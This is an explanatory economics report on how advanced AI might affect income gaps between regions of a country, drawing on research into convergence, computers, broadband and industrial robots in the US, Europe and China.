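# Will advanced AI widen or narrow economic gaps between regions within countries?

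## What a regional gap is and how gaps have moved

Regional inequality is the difference in prosperity between parts of the same country. It can be large and last for generations. Income per person in Connecticut, the richest US state, was $98,879 in 2025, according to *State's Economy Expands 2.4% in 2025* by CBIA, a Connecticut business association. In Mississippi, the poorest, it was $54,531, according to Mappr, a website that compiles official figures.

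Artificial intelligence (AI) could widen or narrow regional gaps. Software that writes, programs and analyzes can now do part of the work that made some cities rich. That could raise pay in places with many programmers and lawyers, or it could reduce demand for them. A small-town firm that adopts these tools could get expert help it once had to look for in a big city. The companies that build AI are concentrated in a few places, while the data centers (buildings full of servers) that run it are often elsewhere.

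In this report, a region is a part of a country, such as a state, province, county or commuting area. A regional gap is the difference in income, wages or employment per person between regions of one country. Regions converge when the gap between them narrows and diverge when it widens.

### Places and people

A regional gap is a difference between regions' averages. Most inequality between people is within regions, since every region has both surgeons and cleaners. *Trends in U.S. Spatial Inequality* (Gaubert, Kline and colleagues, 2021) finds that differences between US county averages made up about 5 percent of the variation in income across individual Americans in 1975 and about 10 percent in 2019. Even in 2019, if every county had had the same average income, roughly nine-tenths of the inequality would have remained.

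Gaps between places and gaps between people can also move in opposite directions. Average incomes diverged across US counties while poverty rates became more alike. Gaubert and colleagues found that the share of people who would have to move for every county to have the same poverty rate fell by about a quarter between the 1990s and 2018. In *Re-examining Regional Income Convergence*, Rinz and Voorheis (2023) traced 93 percent of the divergence in average incomes across states since 1969 to the top five percentiles of earners. So if AI made a few thousand people in one metropolitan area very rich, the regional gap would widen even if everyone else's pay stayed the same.

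### Two tests of convergence

Economists test for convergence in two ways, and the results can disagree. In the growth test (the technical name is beta-convergence) they check whether regions that started poorer grew faster. They fit a line through all the regions:

growth = a + b × ln(starting income)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which makes equal percentage differences count equally. A negative b means poorer regions grew faster. The yearly speed of catch-up over T years is −ln(1 + b) / T.

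In the simpler spread test (sigma-convergence), economists compare how far apart regional incomes are at the start and end of a period, usually using the standard deviation of their logarithms. A value of 0.18 means, loosely, that a typical region's income is about 18 percent above or below the average.

Imagine a country of three equally populous regions called Capital, Midland and Upland, and three different decades that it might live through.

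| | Capital | Midland | Upland | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $50,000 | $40,000 | $32,000 | 0.18 |
| Catch-up decade | $60,000 (+20%) | $50,000 (+25%) | $41,600 (+30%) | 0.15 |
| Oil decade | $60,000 (+20%) | $40,000 (0%) | $64,000 (+100%) | 0.21 |
| AI decade | $65,000 (+30%) | $48,000 (+20%) | $35,200 (+10%) | 0.25 |

In the catch-up decade, the slope b is −0.18, a catch-up speed of 2 percent a year, and the spread falls, so the country passes both tests. Even so, the difference in dollars between Capital and Upland grows from $18,000 to $18,400, because a smaller percentage of a larger income can still be more money. The same thing happened between rural and urban America. Brown and Beckemeyer (2026), in *Catching Up or Falling Behind*, found that rural income rose from 82 percent of urban income in 1970 to 90 percent in 2023, while the gap in inflation-adjusted dollars grew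 from $4,500 to $4,700. A regional gap can be reported as a ratio or in dollars, and most economists use the ratio.

The two tests give different results for the oil decade. Upland, the poorest region, grows fastest by far, so the country passes the growth test. But Upland ends up far ahead of the other two regions, Midland stagnates, and the spread is wider than before. Changes this dramatic are rare in real countries, but local booms and busts push regions apart all the time, and they can outweigh a mild tendency for poorer regions to catch up. Gaubert and colleagues note that after the mid-1990s the poorer US states still grew slightly faster than the richer ones, but the spread across states rose strongly.

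In this example's AI decade, every region gets richer and the gap widens on both tests. Upland's income rises by a tenth but drops from 64 to 54 percent of Capital's. So "AI will benefit every region" and "AI will widen the regional gap" can both be true. A gap can also narrow without making anyone better off. If AI cut Capital's income by a tenth and changed nothing elsewhere, the spread would shrink from 0.18 to 0.14.

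### Why big cities pay more, and cost more

Much of the gap between regions is a gap between big cities and everywhere else. Agglomeration is the gain in productivity that firms and workers get from being near many others. Workers learn from one another, employers find the right specialist sooner, and firms share suppliers that none could support alone. Economists summarize the effect on pay with the wage-size elasticity, the percentage by which wages rise when a city's population or density is one percent larger. If the elasticity were 0.05, wages would be about 12 percent higher in a city with ten times the population.

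Part of that advantage goes to landlords. People move to where wages are high, land near the jobs is limited, and rents rise until newcomers gain little by moving in. If a renter who spends a third of her income on housing moves to a city where pay is 20 percent higher and rents are 30 percent higher, the extra rent takes up about half of her raise.

Income per person in metropolitan New York was $69,000 in 2021, against $32,000 in Saginaw, Michigan, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Geographic Inequality on the Rise in the U.S.* (2023). Prices in New York were 26 percent higher, so the New York income was worth about $55,000 at Saginaw prices, or about 1.7 times Saginaw's instead of more than double. The same correction reduces the spread in income across all US localities from 0.31 to 0.25, which leaves most of the gap.

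Correcting for local prices can also change which places look poor. In *Are place-based policies targeting the wrong distressed areas?*, the economist Jed Kolko compared the official US poverty rate, which ignores local prices, with a supplemental rate that adjusts for them. Poverty is highest in rural counties and small towns by the official rate, but in the largest metropolitan areas by the supplemental rate.

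### The United States since 1929

For most of the twentieth century, poorer American regions gained quickly on richer ones. Income per person in the Southeast rose from 41 percent of New England's in 1929 to 82 percent in 1980, according to two series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, *Per Capita Personal Income in the Southeast BEA Region* and *Per Capita Personal Income in the New England BEA Region*. A Chicago Fed blog credits much of the convergence to the South, where governments invested heavily in schools and roads, and manufacturers followed.

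State incomes converged at 1.8 percent a year from 1880 to 1980, according to *Why Has Regional Income Convergence in the U.S. Declined?* (Ganong and Shoag, 2016). At that speed the average gap halves in a little under 40 years. From 1990 to 2010 the rate was less than half as high, and just before the 2008 recession there was almost no convergence. Ganong and Shoag roughly calculate that convergence between states produced about 30 percent of the fall in hourly wage inequality between 1940 and 1980.

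Economists still disagree about why regional incomes stopped converging. Ganong and Shoag attribute much of the change to house prices in rich states, which kept lower-paid workers from moving there. Other economists emphasize computers, which raised the pay of educated workers in the cities that already had the most such workers.

The date when regional gaps began to widen again depends on the measure. Southeastern income had fallen back to 74 percent of New England's by 1988 and was at 73 percent in 2019. The spread across counties rose steadily from 1975. The spread across states rose in the 1980s, fell in the early 1990s, and then began a lasting rise. "Around 1980" is a fair summary, though the change was not a single event.

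Since then, gaps have changed mostly because income has grown fastest in the richest places. The Department of Commerce measured the spread of income per person, before government benefits, across metropolitan areas, smaller towns and rural counties, and found that it rose from 0.22 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2021. Over that period, inflation-adjusted income grew by 55 to 57 percent in the poorer localities, 70 percent in the middle one, and 172 percent near the very top. Benefits such as Social Security and Medicaid offset much of this difference because more of that money goes to poorer places. With benefits included, the 2021 spread was 0.23.

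Brown and Beckemeyer find that poorer counties' catch-up has slowed but never stopped. The rate fell from 1.5 percent a year in 1970–90 to 1.1 percent in 2010–23, and from 2.6 percent to 1.1 percent for rural counties. Their method explains much of the difference between this result and evidence that gaps are widening. They compare counties within the same state and adjust for schooling, age and industry. A poor county can gain on similar counties in its state while all of them fall further behind San Francisco and Boston. Without such adjustments, Jane Dokko (2026), in *Why Economic Policy Analysis Needs a Regional Lens*, reports that output grew by 77.2 percent between 2001 and 2023 in the fifth of counties with the highest household incomes, and by 39.5 percent in the lowest fifth. Employment grew by 33.2 percent in the highest fifth and 8 percent in the lowest.

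Regional gaps have not moved in one direction since 2020. Pandemic benefits narrowed the gap for a while, and wages in 2022 were somewhat more even across the country than in the two years before. Kolko found that in 2023 the gap in local incomes before benefits was the widest since at least 1969. The big regions, however, have moved closer together. Median household income rose by 4.7 percent a year in the South and West from 2019 to 2024, against 4.2 percent in the Midwest and 4.1 percent in the Northeast, according to S&P Global's *Picture This* (2025), and in 2024 the South drew level with the Midwest for the first time since the series began in 2005. In 2025 the Southeast's income was back to about 75 percent of New England's.

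Inside those big regions, the gains went mainly to metropolitan areas with many graduates, while rural areas lagged, according to census data described in Axios' *The 3 groups lagging most in America's post-COVID rebound* (2026). John Lettieri, who runs the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, described a remarkable recovery in the poorest counties in an interview carried by the Florida public radio station WJCT (2024), but said they were still losing ground because everywhere else was growing faster. The toy country's AI decade follows the same pattern, but here it happened without AI.

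### Europe and China

Gaps between European Union (EU) member states have narrowed since the eastern countries joined in the 2000s, because their economies have grown faster than the western ones. Within many of those eastern countries, however, regional gaps have widened as the capital took a large part of the growth. Output per person in Prague is close to twice the EU average, while in Severozápad, an old coal and industrial region in the same country, it is around two thirds of that average. Warsaw, Budapest and Bucharest lead the rest of their countries in much the same way. Commuting explains part of Prague's lead, because people who live outside the city add to its output but are not counted among its residents. Even so, the pattern differs from that in the United States, where several metropolitan areas share the lead and Washington is only one of them.

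In China, the gap between the coast and the interior widened after the country opened to trade, most of all in the 1990s. Around the mid-2000s the gap between provinces began to narrow, as factories moved inland for cheaper labor and the government spent heavily on roads, railways and industry in the west. That narrowing had largely stopped by the mid-2010s, and the northeastern provinces, with their old heavy industry, have since fallen behind the south. Regional differences are still much larger than in the United States. By official figures, disposable income per person in 2023 was about 85,000 yuan in Shanghai, more than three times the roughly 25,000 yuan in Gansu, a northwestern province. The ratio between Connecticut and Mississippi is less than two to one.

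### How the size of the unit changes the answer

Suppose that statisticians in the toy country had put Capital and Upland into one province. Its average income would have been $41,000 at the start, against $40,000 in Midland, and $50,100 after the AI decade, against $48,000 in Midland. Nearly all of the divergence would have disappeared from the statistics, even though redrawing the map would not have changed any household's income.

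Something similar happened in the United States. Gaubert and colleagues found that gaps between the country's four broad regions barely changed over 40 years, while gaps between counties within the Northeast and the West grew dramatically. Comparing only the four regions would miss that growth.

Mengesha and Roy (2026), in *Measuring Growth and Convergence at the Urban-Scale*, tested the effect worldwide. They took estimates of economic output for every square kilometer from 1992 to 2019, derived from satellite images of night lights, and totaled them by country, by administrative units of three sizes, and by 8,790 urban areas whose borders follow commuting. Measured catch-up stayed near zero throughout for the administrative units but was clearly stronger for the commuting areas, even compared with administrative units of about the same population. The likely reason is that administrative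 borders often split a labor market or combine part of one with distant countryside, so neither is measured cleanly.

Night lights are a rough gauge of income, and satellite sensors understate the brightest places, which could make poorer cities seem to catch up faster than they do. Mengesha and Roy argue that this cannot explain the sudden jump at the commuting areas. For gaps within countries, a larger problem is that the study pools cities from around the world. More than three quarters of the variation between its urban areas lies between countries, so much of the catch-up it measures may be cities in poor countries gaining on cities in rich ones. It also leaves out rural areas. The study is good evidence that the choice of unit can make convergence appear or disappear, but weak evidence on whether regions within any one country are converging.

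Commuting areas are usually a better unit than counties for studying AI's effects on regional gaps. A software company's office and its programmers' homes are often in different counties, so county figures would count the company's output in one and the programmers' incomes in the other.

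## How computers and the internet changed regional gaps

Regional gaps in the United States stopped narrowing at about the time offices began to adopt computers. When those computers went online in the 1990s, many people expected the gaps to start narrowing again. In *The Death of Distance* (1997), the journalist Frances Cairncross argued that cheap communication would make location matter much less. A firm in a remote town is at a disadvantage because its suppliers and customers are far away. If it can send an order or a design across the country for almost nothing, that disadvantage shrinks, and the remote town should gain more than a city where suppliers and customers are already nearby.

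Part of the forecast came true, as businesses in sparsely populated areas quickly adopted email and the web. By 2000, most larger workplaces had both. But a technology that reaches every region can still widen the gaps between them if richer regions benefit more from it.

### Where the business internet raised wages

*The Internet and Local Wages* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2009) compared wage growth in 2,743 US counties between 1995, when the commercial internet was new to most firms, and 2000, when many had spent heavily on it, to find out which regions gained. It used records from Harte Hanks, a market research company, on the technology in use at 86,879 private workplaces with more than 100 employees. A workplace counted as a user of "advanced" internet only if it had at least two of seven kinds of application, such as software for buying from suppliers, serving customers or running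 company-wide operations. Email and browsing did not count. Large companies spent tens of millions of dollars on these projects and needed skilled staff to make them work.

Across all counties, advanced internet use was only weakly linked to wage growth. Wages grew by about 20 percent in those five years, and a county with average use (about 9 percent of workplaces) gained only a quarter of a percentage point more than a county with none. Large gains appeared in just 163 counties. Before the internet arrived, these counties already had more than 150,000 people each and ranked in the top quarter for income, education and the share of firms in industries that rely on information technology (IT). They made up 6 percent of counties but held 42 percent of the US population.

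| 1995–2000 | The 163 well-off counties | The other 2,580 |
|---|---|---|
| Wage growth | 28.6% | 20.5% |
| Part linked to advanced internet | 6.5 points | 0.2 points |

Advanced internet accounted for more than half of the 8-point difference in wage growth between the two groups. The result held when the economists left out Santa Clara or San Francisco, so it did not depend on Silicon Valley. Fairfax in Virginia and Travis County in Texas, which contains Austin, also had heavy internet use and fast wage growth.

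To gain from advanced internet, a county needed a large population, high incomes and firms that already used a lot of IT, as well as many graduates. Those firms could connect computers they already owned, and big cities had the specialists to do it. Low unemployment also mattered, because employers then had to raise pay to get the people they wanted. Kalamazoo in Michigan and the county around Huntsville, Alabama, had plenty of advanced internet but below-average wage growth. In the old industrial states of the Midwest and Northeast, Forman and colleagues found no link between advanced internet and wage growth.

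Internet use might have been a result of growth, since fast-growing places could buy more technology. Forman and colleagues tested this by looking at wages before the internet spread. From 1991 to 1995, the well-off counties that would later use the most advanced internet were not pulling ahead. The link between internet use and wage growth appeared in 1996 and remained. The economists also predicted each county's internet use from the number of programmers its companies employed in other counties, which should have little to do with local wages, and got similar results. Both checks make it more likely that the internet caused the faster wage growth, but they cannot rule out other changes that began to favor the same counties in 1996, such as the stock-market money that poured into technology firms.

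The gain seems to have been a one-time increase. Between 1999 and 2005, a period in which many internet companies collapsed, the 163 counties kept their lead but did not extend it. In the published version of the study, Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2012) called it a puzzle that the internet was widespread but its economic payoffs were not. They did not adjust wages for housing costs, so some of the gain probably went to landlords in the 163 counties.

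### Why cheap computing favored dense cities

Eckert, Ganapati and Walsh (2020), in *Urban-Biased Growth*, studied a longer period, 1980 to 2015, and proposed a reason why cheaper computing would favor big cities. They used federal records on all private nonfarm employers and sorted 722 commuting areas into ten groups by population density. In 1980 the average worker in the densest group, New York and Chicago, earned 32 percent more than the average worker in the sparsest. By 2015 the gap was 71 percent. The gap had hardly changed in the three decades before 1980.

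Almost all of this widening came from business services, a sector that includes finance, law, consulting, software and office support. It employed 20 percent of American workers in 1980 and 26 percent in 2015. Within the sector, the pay advantage of the densest places over the sparsest rose from 40 to 117 percent, while in the rest of the economy it barely changed. Workplaces with at least 100 employees accounted for most of the change. Education explains little of it. Business-service workers without a degree also gained more in dense cities, while the pay of graduates in other sectors, such as doctors, grew at about the same rate everywhere.

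Eckert and colleagues trace the change to the falling price of IT, in four steps.

First, computers and software became much cheaper across the whole country. The price cut had no geography of its own.

Second, large firms gained most from IT. A trading system or a client database costs a lot to build but little to extend to another hundred people, so larger firms can make more use of it. In the data, IT spending per worker rises with firm size, most steeply in business services. *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, by Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues, also finds that IT helps larger firms more, because it lets them copy an efficient way of working across many sites and markets.

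Third, large business-service firms are concentrated in dense cities. Land and labor are expensive there, so opening an office is profitable only for a firm that expects to do a lot of business from it.

Fourth, the savings go to workers as higher wages. Cheaper IT makes these firms more profitable, so new ones open and existing ones expand. They compete for the same workers, which raises pay until the extra profit is gone.

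The size of the wage rise depends on how much firms spend on IT compared with labor. Leaving out the cost of office land, which the full model includes, the rule for a small change in price is roughly:

wage rise (%) = (IT spending ÷ labor spending) × fall in IT price (%)

Suppose a bank in the toy country's Capital spends $8 on IT for every $100 of wages, and an accounting office in Upland spends $2. If IT becomes 25 percent cheaper, the bank saves $2 per $100 of wages and the accounting office saves 50 cents. Competition for staff can then raise wages by about 2 percent in Capital and 0.5 percent in Upland, so the same price cut can widen the gap between the two regions.

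Another effect in the model works against big cities. Skilled staff and IT are hard to substitute for each other, so pay takes up a larger share of a firm's costs in a high-wage city, and cheaper IT matters less there. Whether this effect outweighs the one that favors big cities depends on how strongly IT use rises with firm size. When Eckert and colleagues removed that link from the model, nearly all of the widening disappeared.

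Overall, the wage-density elasticity (the wage-size elasticity with size measured by population density) rose from 0.063 in 1980 to 0.102 in 2015. This means wages in a place ten times as dense as another were about 16 percent higher in 1980 and about 26 percent higher in 2015.

It is less certain how much of that rise is due to IT prices. Eckert and colleagues estimated this by letting only the price of IT and the national share of graduates change in their model and comparing the result with the actual rise. IT prices accounted for practically all of the rise in a May 2024 version, but about 75 percent in the latest revision, from October 2025 (Eckert, Ganapati and Walsh 2025). The estimate is sensitive to how easily firms can replace workers with IT. The 2024 version took its main value for this from a study of IT in particular. With a lower value, which other researchers had estimated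 for machinery in manufacturing, IT prices explained only about half of the rise, and with a higher one the model produced a rise more than three times as large as the actual one. The direction of the effect is much better supported than the 75 percent figure.

Eckert and colleagues also sorted commuting areas by their 1980 wages instead of their density, and found that wages grew at about the same rate in every group. Poor areas stopped catching up with rich ones but did not fall further behind. The two rankings give different results because many thinly populated areas paid well in 1980 and some dense ones did not. The IT mechanism therefore explains why dense cities pulled ahead of everywhere else, but it explains less of the gap between rich and poor regions.

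The effects of cheaper IT also do not always show up in city wages. *Urban-Biased Structural Change* (Wong, Novy and colleagues, 2026) found that in France, too, large service firms expanded in dense cities while large manufacturers left. House prices there rose sharply, but wages did not rise enough to offset this. Wong and colleagues suggest that the growth brought more restaurants, shops and other local services, which made the cities more attractive, so people were willing to live there without a matching raise. The wage gap between a city and the rest of the country can therefore understate how much more the city's economy has grown.

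### Routine office jobs and local services

Cheap computing also changed which jobs cities had. *IT and Urban Polarization* (Eeckhout, Hedtrich and Pinheiro, 2021) combined census data on workers with the IT budgets of more than 200,000 workplaces. Firms in cities with high rents spent more on IT per worker, and those cities lost routine office jobs, such as bookkeeping and data entry, faster than cheaper cities did. These jobs made up a larger share of employment in expensive cities than in cheap ones in 1990, but a smaller share by 2015.

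A computer costs about the same in New York as in Saginaw, Michigan, but a bookkeeper in New York needs a higher salary to cover the higher rent. A firm in New York therefore saves more by giving the bookkeeper's work to a computer. The published version of the study, which the American Economic Association summarized in *IT investment and the earnings distribution* (2026), used a model to estimate what would have happened if IT prices had stayed at their 1990 level instead of falling by 65 percent. The difference between expensive and cheap cities in the loss of routine office jobs would have been about 30 percent smaller, so most of the difference has other causes.

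Losing these jobs did not necessarily make a city poorer on average. If a city has 100 bookkeepers earning $50,000 and 100 engineers earning $100,000, and half the bookkeepers lose their jobs and leave, the average wage rises from $75,000 to about $83,000 even though nobody has had a raise. In practice, the engineers probably do get a raise. Eeckhout and colleagues estimated that cheaper IT accounts for half of the 1990–2015 growth in the pay gap between routine and non-routine office jobs, and that the gap widened more in expensive cities.

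Many of the displaced workers did not leave, though. Autor and Dorn (2012), in *The Growth of Low Skill Service Jobs*, compared local labor markets by how much routine work they did before computers became cheap. The places that did the most routine work later adopted more computers. Their less educated workers moved into service jobs such as cleaning, cooking, child care and security, and more graduates arrived. Pay grew faster for the highest and lowest earners than for those in the middle. Neither computers nor workers in other cities could do these service jobs, so demand for them held up as better-paid residents spent more. A city that computerized early could keep most of its people in work while losing many of its middle-income jobs.

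The effect of computers on wage inequality appears larger inside cities than between them. Eeckhout and colleagues found that wage inequality between metropolitan areas was almost constant from 1990 to 2015, while inequality within them grew. This can be consistent with the widening that Eckert and colleagues describe, because the two studies measure different things. Eeckhout and colleagues looked at the spread of individual wages among full-time workers aged 25 to 54 in metropolitan areas. Eckert and colleagues looked at average pay across the continental United States, including rural areas, starting ten years earlier. Most wage inequality is within places, so average pay can rise noticeably faster in dense cities without changing the overall spread of wages by much.

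### Broadband brought jobs but not higher wages

Big companies paid for the systems described so far. Governments, however, can extend broadband to places where the market has not provided it, and they have often done so to help those places catch up. The US stimulus law of 2009 set aside $7.2 billion for broadband.

In *Broadband and Local Growth*, Kolko (2010) compared ZIP-code-sized areas from 1999 to 2006, when the average number of broadband providers per area rose from 3.4 to 11.2. Going from no provider to between one and three was associated with about 6 percentage points more job growth over the seven years. The link was stronger in sparsely populated areas, as the 1990s forecast implied, and in industries that rely on IT.

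Providers may choose to build where they expect growth, so Kolko also used the steepness of the land. Hills make cables more expensive to lay, which delays broadband for reasons unrelated to the local economy. The results suggested, though not conclusively, that broadband caused some of the growth. The data were also rough, counting the providers with at least one subscriber in an area but not measuring speed, price or how many homes could get a connection.

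Residents of the areas that gained broadband saw little of the benefit. Population grew along with jobs, so the share of adults in work stayed the same. The average wage did not change either, and working from home did not become more common. Property owners may have gained from higher land values, and local governments from a larger tax base. Earlier research that Kolko reviews found a similar pattern. In rural counties with better broadband, for example, jobs grew faster, but in most years income per person did not.

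Norway offers a cleaner test because its government wanted affordable broadband in every household but had limited funding, so municipalities got access at different times. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) uses these differences in timing between 2001 and 2007, along with tax and employment records for the whole population. Where broadband became available, wages and employment rose among people with a college degree and fell among people without one. In firms with broadband, graduates became more productive and did more analysis and problem solving, while other workers became less productive because the new systems could take over their routine tasks. Firms that already had computers and skilled staff were also quicker to connect.

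Akerman and colleagues compared workers, not regions, but their results imply that broadband can raise average pay in an educated region and lower it in a less educated one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that broadband raises graduates' pay by 2 percent and lowers everyone else's by 0.5 percent. If graduates earn 40 percent of a region's pay, total pay rises by 0.5 percent. If they earn 10 percent, total pay falls by 0.25 percent.

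There is less evidence from China on how the internet affected regional gaps. Cai and Wu (2026), in *Identifying the growth effect of internet penetration*, compared Chinese cities from 2005 to 2019 and linked the spread of broadband to faster economic growth. This average effect across all cities does not show whether poorer cities gained more than richer ones.

American evidence suggests that infrastructure did little to raise local pay where people lacked the skills to use it. Forman and colleagues noted that most subsidies for internet access included little or no money for training, and they expected such subsidies to have little economic effect in thinly populated areas. Kolko's results are somewhat more encouraging because jobs did increase, and a town that is losing people may value growth even if wages stay the same.

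### How AI resembles these technologies and how it differs

AI software, like a computer, costs about the same everywhere, but wages and rents vary. A firm in San Francisco therefore saves more than a firm in Saginaw by using AI for the same task. Christoph Hedtrich, one of the economists behind the study of routine office jobs, told the American Economic Association that AI's effects "should be particularly pronounced in expensive cities." If he is right, rich regions will see the largest changes to office work, and probably the earliest.

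Whether those changes raise or lower pay in rich regions depends on the kind of work AI does. Eeckhout and colleagues estimated the elasticity of substitution between IT and workers, which is the percentage by which a firm increases its IT per worker when IT becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages. For routine office workers, such as bookkeepers, it was 2.5, so cheaper IT displaced them. For scientists, engineers and similar workers it was 0.87, and cheaper IT made them more valuable. These estimates describe the IT of 1990 to 2015. Generative AI can now do much of what programmers, analysts and lawyers do. If the elasticity for their work is now closer to that for bookkeeping, AI could displace some of the best-paid workers in expensive cities. The regional gap would then narrow, mostly because rich regions lost income. But if legal advice and software became cheaper, customers could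 buy much more of them, which would protect some of those jobs.

AI may also change the link between firm size and IT that Eckert and colleagues' explanation depends on. In the 1990s, only large companies could afford advanced internet systems. Today, a two-person accounting office can subscribe to an AI assistant for about the same price per user as a bank, which should spread the gains more evenly across firms, and so across regions. This may not hold for agentic AI systems, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. To use them well, a company may have to connect them to its records, check their work and reorganize jobs around them, and a large company can spread those costs over more employees. AI assistants would then resemble email, which nearly every workplace got and which had no measurable effect on local wages, while agentic systems would be closer to the advanced internet,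 which raised wages in the 163 counties.

The largest difference between AI and earlier technologies concerns skills. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) use a labor-market model that distinguishes between AI that speeds up a task, AI that automates it and AI that makes it simpler. Broadband had effects like the first two in Norway, where it helped graduates with complex work and replaced other workers in routine work. Simplifying a task lowers the skill needed to do it, which could help regions with few graduates, where a lack of skilled people limited what earlier technologies could do. A good internet connection could put a firm in touch with a distant expert, but the firm still needed someone who could carry out the advice. AI may reduce that need, and if it does, poorer regions could gain more from it than they did from broadband.

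## How industrial robots affected manufacturing regions

Industrial robots changed factory work, so they affected different places from computers, which mainly changed office work and had their largest effects in dense, expensive cities. An industrial robot is a machine that runs without a human operator and can be reprogrammed for several manual tasks, such as welding, painting and packing, unlike a loom or a conveyor belt, which has only one purpose. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) reports that the United States had about 0.4 robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s and 1.4 by the late 2000s. Car makers used 38 percent of all industrial robots, so regions with car plants got many and most other regions got few.

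### How a shift-share design works

The main data on robots come from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body that surveys suppliers. It publishes counts by country and industry, but not by region. Economists fill the gap with a shift-share design. The "shift" is the nationwide change in each industry, here the number of robots added per thousand workers. The "share" is the part of a region's workforce that was in that industry beforehand. Multiplying the two for each industry and adding up the results gives the number of robots a region probably received:

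predicted robots = sum over industries of (local share of workers × robots added nationwide)

Suppose that Midland in the toy country has many car plants and Upland has few.

| | Robots added per 1,000 workers, nationwide | Share of Midland's workers | Share of Upland's workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car plants | 40 | 10% | 1% |
| Food processing | 5 | 4% | 10% |
| Everything else | 0 | 86% | 89% |
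| **Predicted robots per 1,000 workers** | | **4.2** | **0.9** |

Over the same years, the share of adults in work falls by 2 percentage points in Midland and 0.35 points in Upland. Midland has 3.3 more predicted robots per thousand workers, and its share falls by 1.65 points more, so each extra robot per thousand workers is associated with an additional fall of half a point. A real study makes this comparison across hundreds of regions and adjusts for differences such as age and education.

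The half-point estimate only compares one region with another. It would be the same if a national boom had added 3 points to employment in both, so economists need further assumptions to estimate how many jobs the whole country lost.

Local events can also affect how many robots firms buy. A car maker might automate because its union won a large raise, or put off buying robots during a local slump. Economists therefore often predict a region's robot adoption from how much the same industries adopted robots in other countries, where an American union or recession should have little influence.

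### The assumption and the main criticism

The estimate is right only if Midland would have done as well as Upland without the robots. *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024) describes two ways to defend that assumption.

One way to justify the estimated effect of robots is to argue that regions with many car workers and regions with few would have followed the same path without robots. This is hard to believe, because a region's share of car workers also affects how much it suffers from expensive oil or foreign competition. Borusyak and colleagues call such shares "generic" and give the American robot study as an example.

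The other is to argue that the spread of robots across industries was almost random, because it depended on technical factors unrelated to how the industries were otherwise doing. Car regions can then differ from other regions in many ways without biasing the estimate. But the argument requires a large number of industries. With only a few, even truly random assignment could by chance give most of the robots to an industry that was already in trouble.

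The main criticism of the robot studies is that their results may partly reflect other changes in the car industry. Acemoglu and Restrepo used data on 19 industries, but the share of workers in car making alone explains 67 percent of the variation in the predicted number of robots across American commuting areas. If car makers lost customers to foreign rivals in the same years, the method could wrongly attribute some of those job losses to robots.

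The design can also make results look more certain than they are. Two towns with many car plants are both affected by shocks to the car industry, so they are not independent pieces of evidence, but the usual margin of error is calculated as if they were. Newer methods correct for this.

### Losses in America's industrial regions

Acemoglu and Restrepo studied 722 US commuting areas from 1990 to 2007. They measured each area's exposure to robots using its industry shares in 1970, before most robots arrived, and the spread of robots in five European countries that were ahead of the US. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and hourly wages by 0.77 percent, compared with other areas.

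Most of the jobs lost were in manufacturing, among assemblers, machinists, welders and similar workers. Construction, shops and personal services also lost jobs, because people who earned less spent less. About three-quarters of the people robots left without work had stopped looking for it. Computers had helped graduates, but robots did not help workers at any level of education, including those with a master's degree or doctorate.

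The losses were very uneven. Much of the country gained fewer than 0.7 predicted robots per thousand workers. Parts of Kentucky, Tennessee, Missouri and some other states gained two to five, and parts of Texas and the Rust Belt, the old industrial region around the Great Lakes, gained five to ten. Detroit had about nine more per thousand workers than West Palm Beach, Florida. The effects are slightly larger when measured per predicted robot, at 0.45 percentage points of employment and 0.88 percent of wages. At that rate, Detroit's losses exceeded West Palm Beach's by about 4 percentage points of employment and 8 percent of wages. Most places were much closer together. Pittsburgh, which ranked above three-quarters of areas in predicted robots, had only about one more per thousand workers than Omaha, which ranked above a quarter of areas.

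Several checks support the result. Between 1970 and 1990, the areas that would later get the most robots had no unusual trend in wages or employment. Output grew in the industries that used more robots, so weak demand for their products is an unlikely explanation. The corrected margins of error were similar to the original ones. When Acemoglu and Restrepo separated car making from other industries, a predicted robot reduced employment by 0.46 points in car making and 0.37 points in the other industries. The car industry's other troubles therefore probably do not explain the whole effect, but they could explain part of it, because a shock that began after 1990 would not show up in the earlier trends.

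The country as a whole lost less than the local figures suggest, because robots made goods cheaper for buyers everywhere and raised profits for owners who often lived elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model to include these benefits, and estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the national employment rate by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. MIT's business school puts the total loss at about 400,000 jobs. The national estimate is less certain than the local one because it relies on assumptions, including that a robot makes the work it takes over about 30 percent cheaper.

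In 1990, areas that would later get many robots had nearly the same wages and employment as areas that would get few. Robots therefore made some middle-income regions poorer without directly widening the gap between rich and poor regions. In the toy country, an 8 percent fall in Midland's income would raise the spread only from 0.18 to 0.19, while the same fall in Upland would raise it to 0.22.

Evidence on the years after the 2008 recession is mixed. The Century Foundation, a think tank, found that robots were associated with higher wages for some less-educated workers, including young women, and had no significant effect on less-educated adults overall. It also found that manufacturing workers were still worse off. Acemoglu and Restrepo still estimate negative effects on both jobs and wages for 2000 to 2014.

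### Why German regions did not lose jobs overall

Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States, but its industrial regions did not lose jobs overall. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same design to 402 German counties from 1994 to 2014. The counties with the most predicted robots were Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen, BMW and Audi have plants. Each robot eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but the same county gained about 2.0 service jobs.

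With the corrected margins of error, both the loss and the gain could be zero. The total is more informative. The best estimate is a gain of 0.3 jobs per robot, with a margin of error from a loss of about two to a gain of about two and a half. Even a loss of two jobs per robot would be much smaller than the American loss of six.

Several things may explain the difference. German employers kept more of their workers. In counties predicted to have more robots, existing factory workers were more likely to stay at the same plant, usually by moving to a different, often better-paid occupation. Young people bore most of the loss because factories hired fewer of them, and more of them went to university and started work in services.

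Unions may have limited the loss of manufacturing jobs. Dauth and colleagues found that the loss was about three times as large in counties with low union membership as in those with high membership. These estimates are imprecise, and the two groups of counties may differ in other ways.

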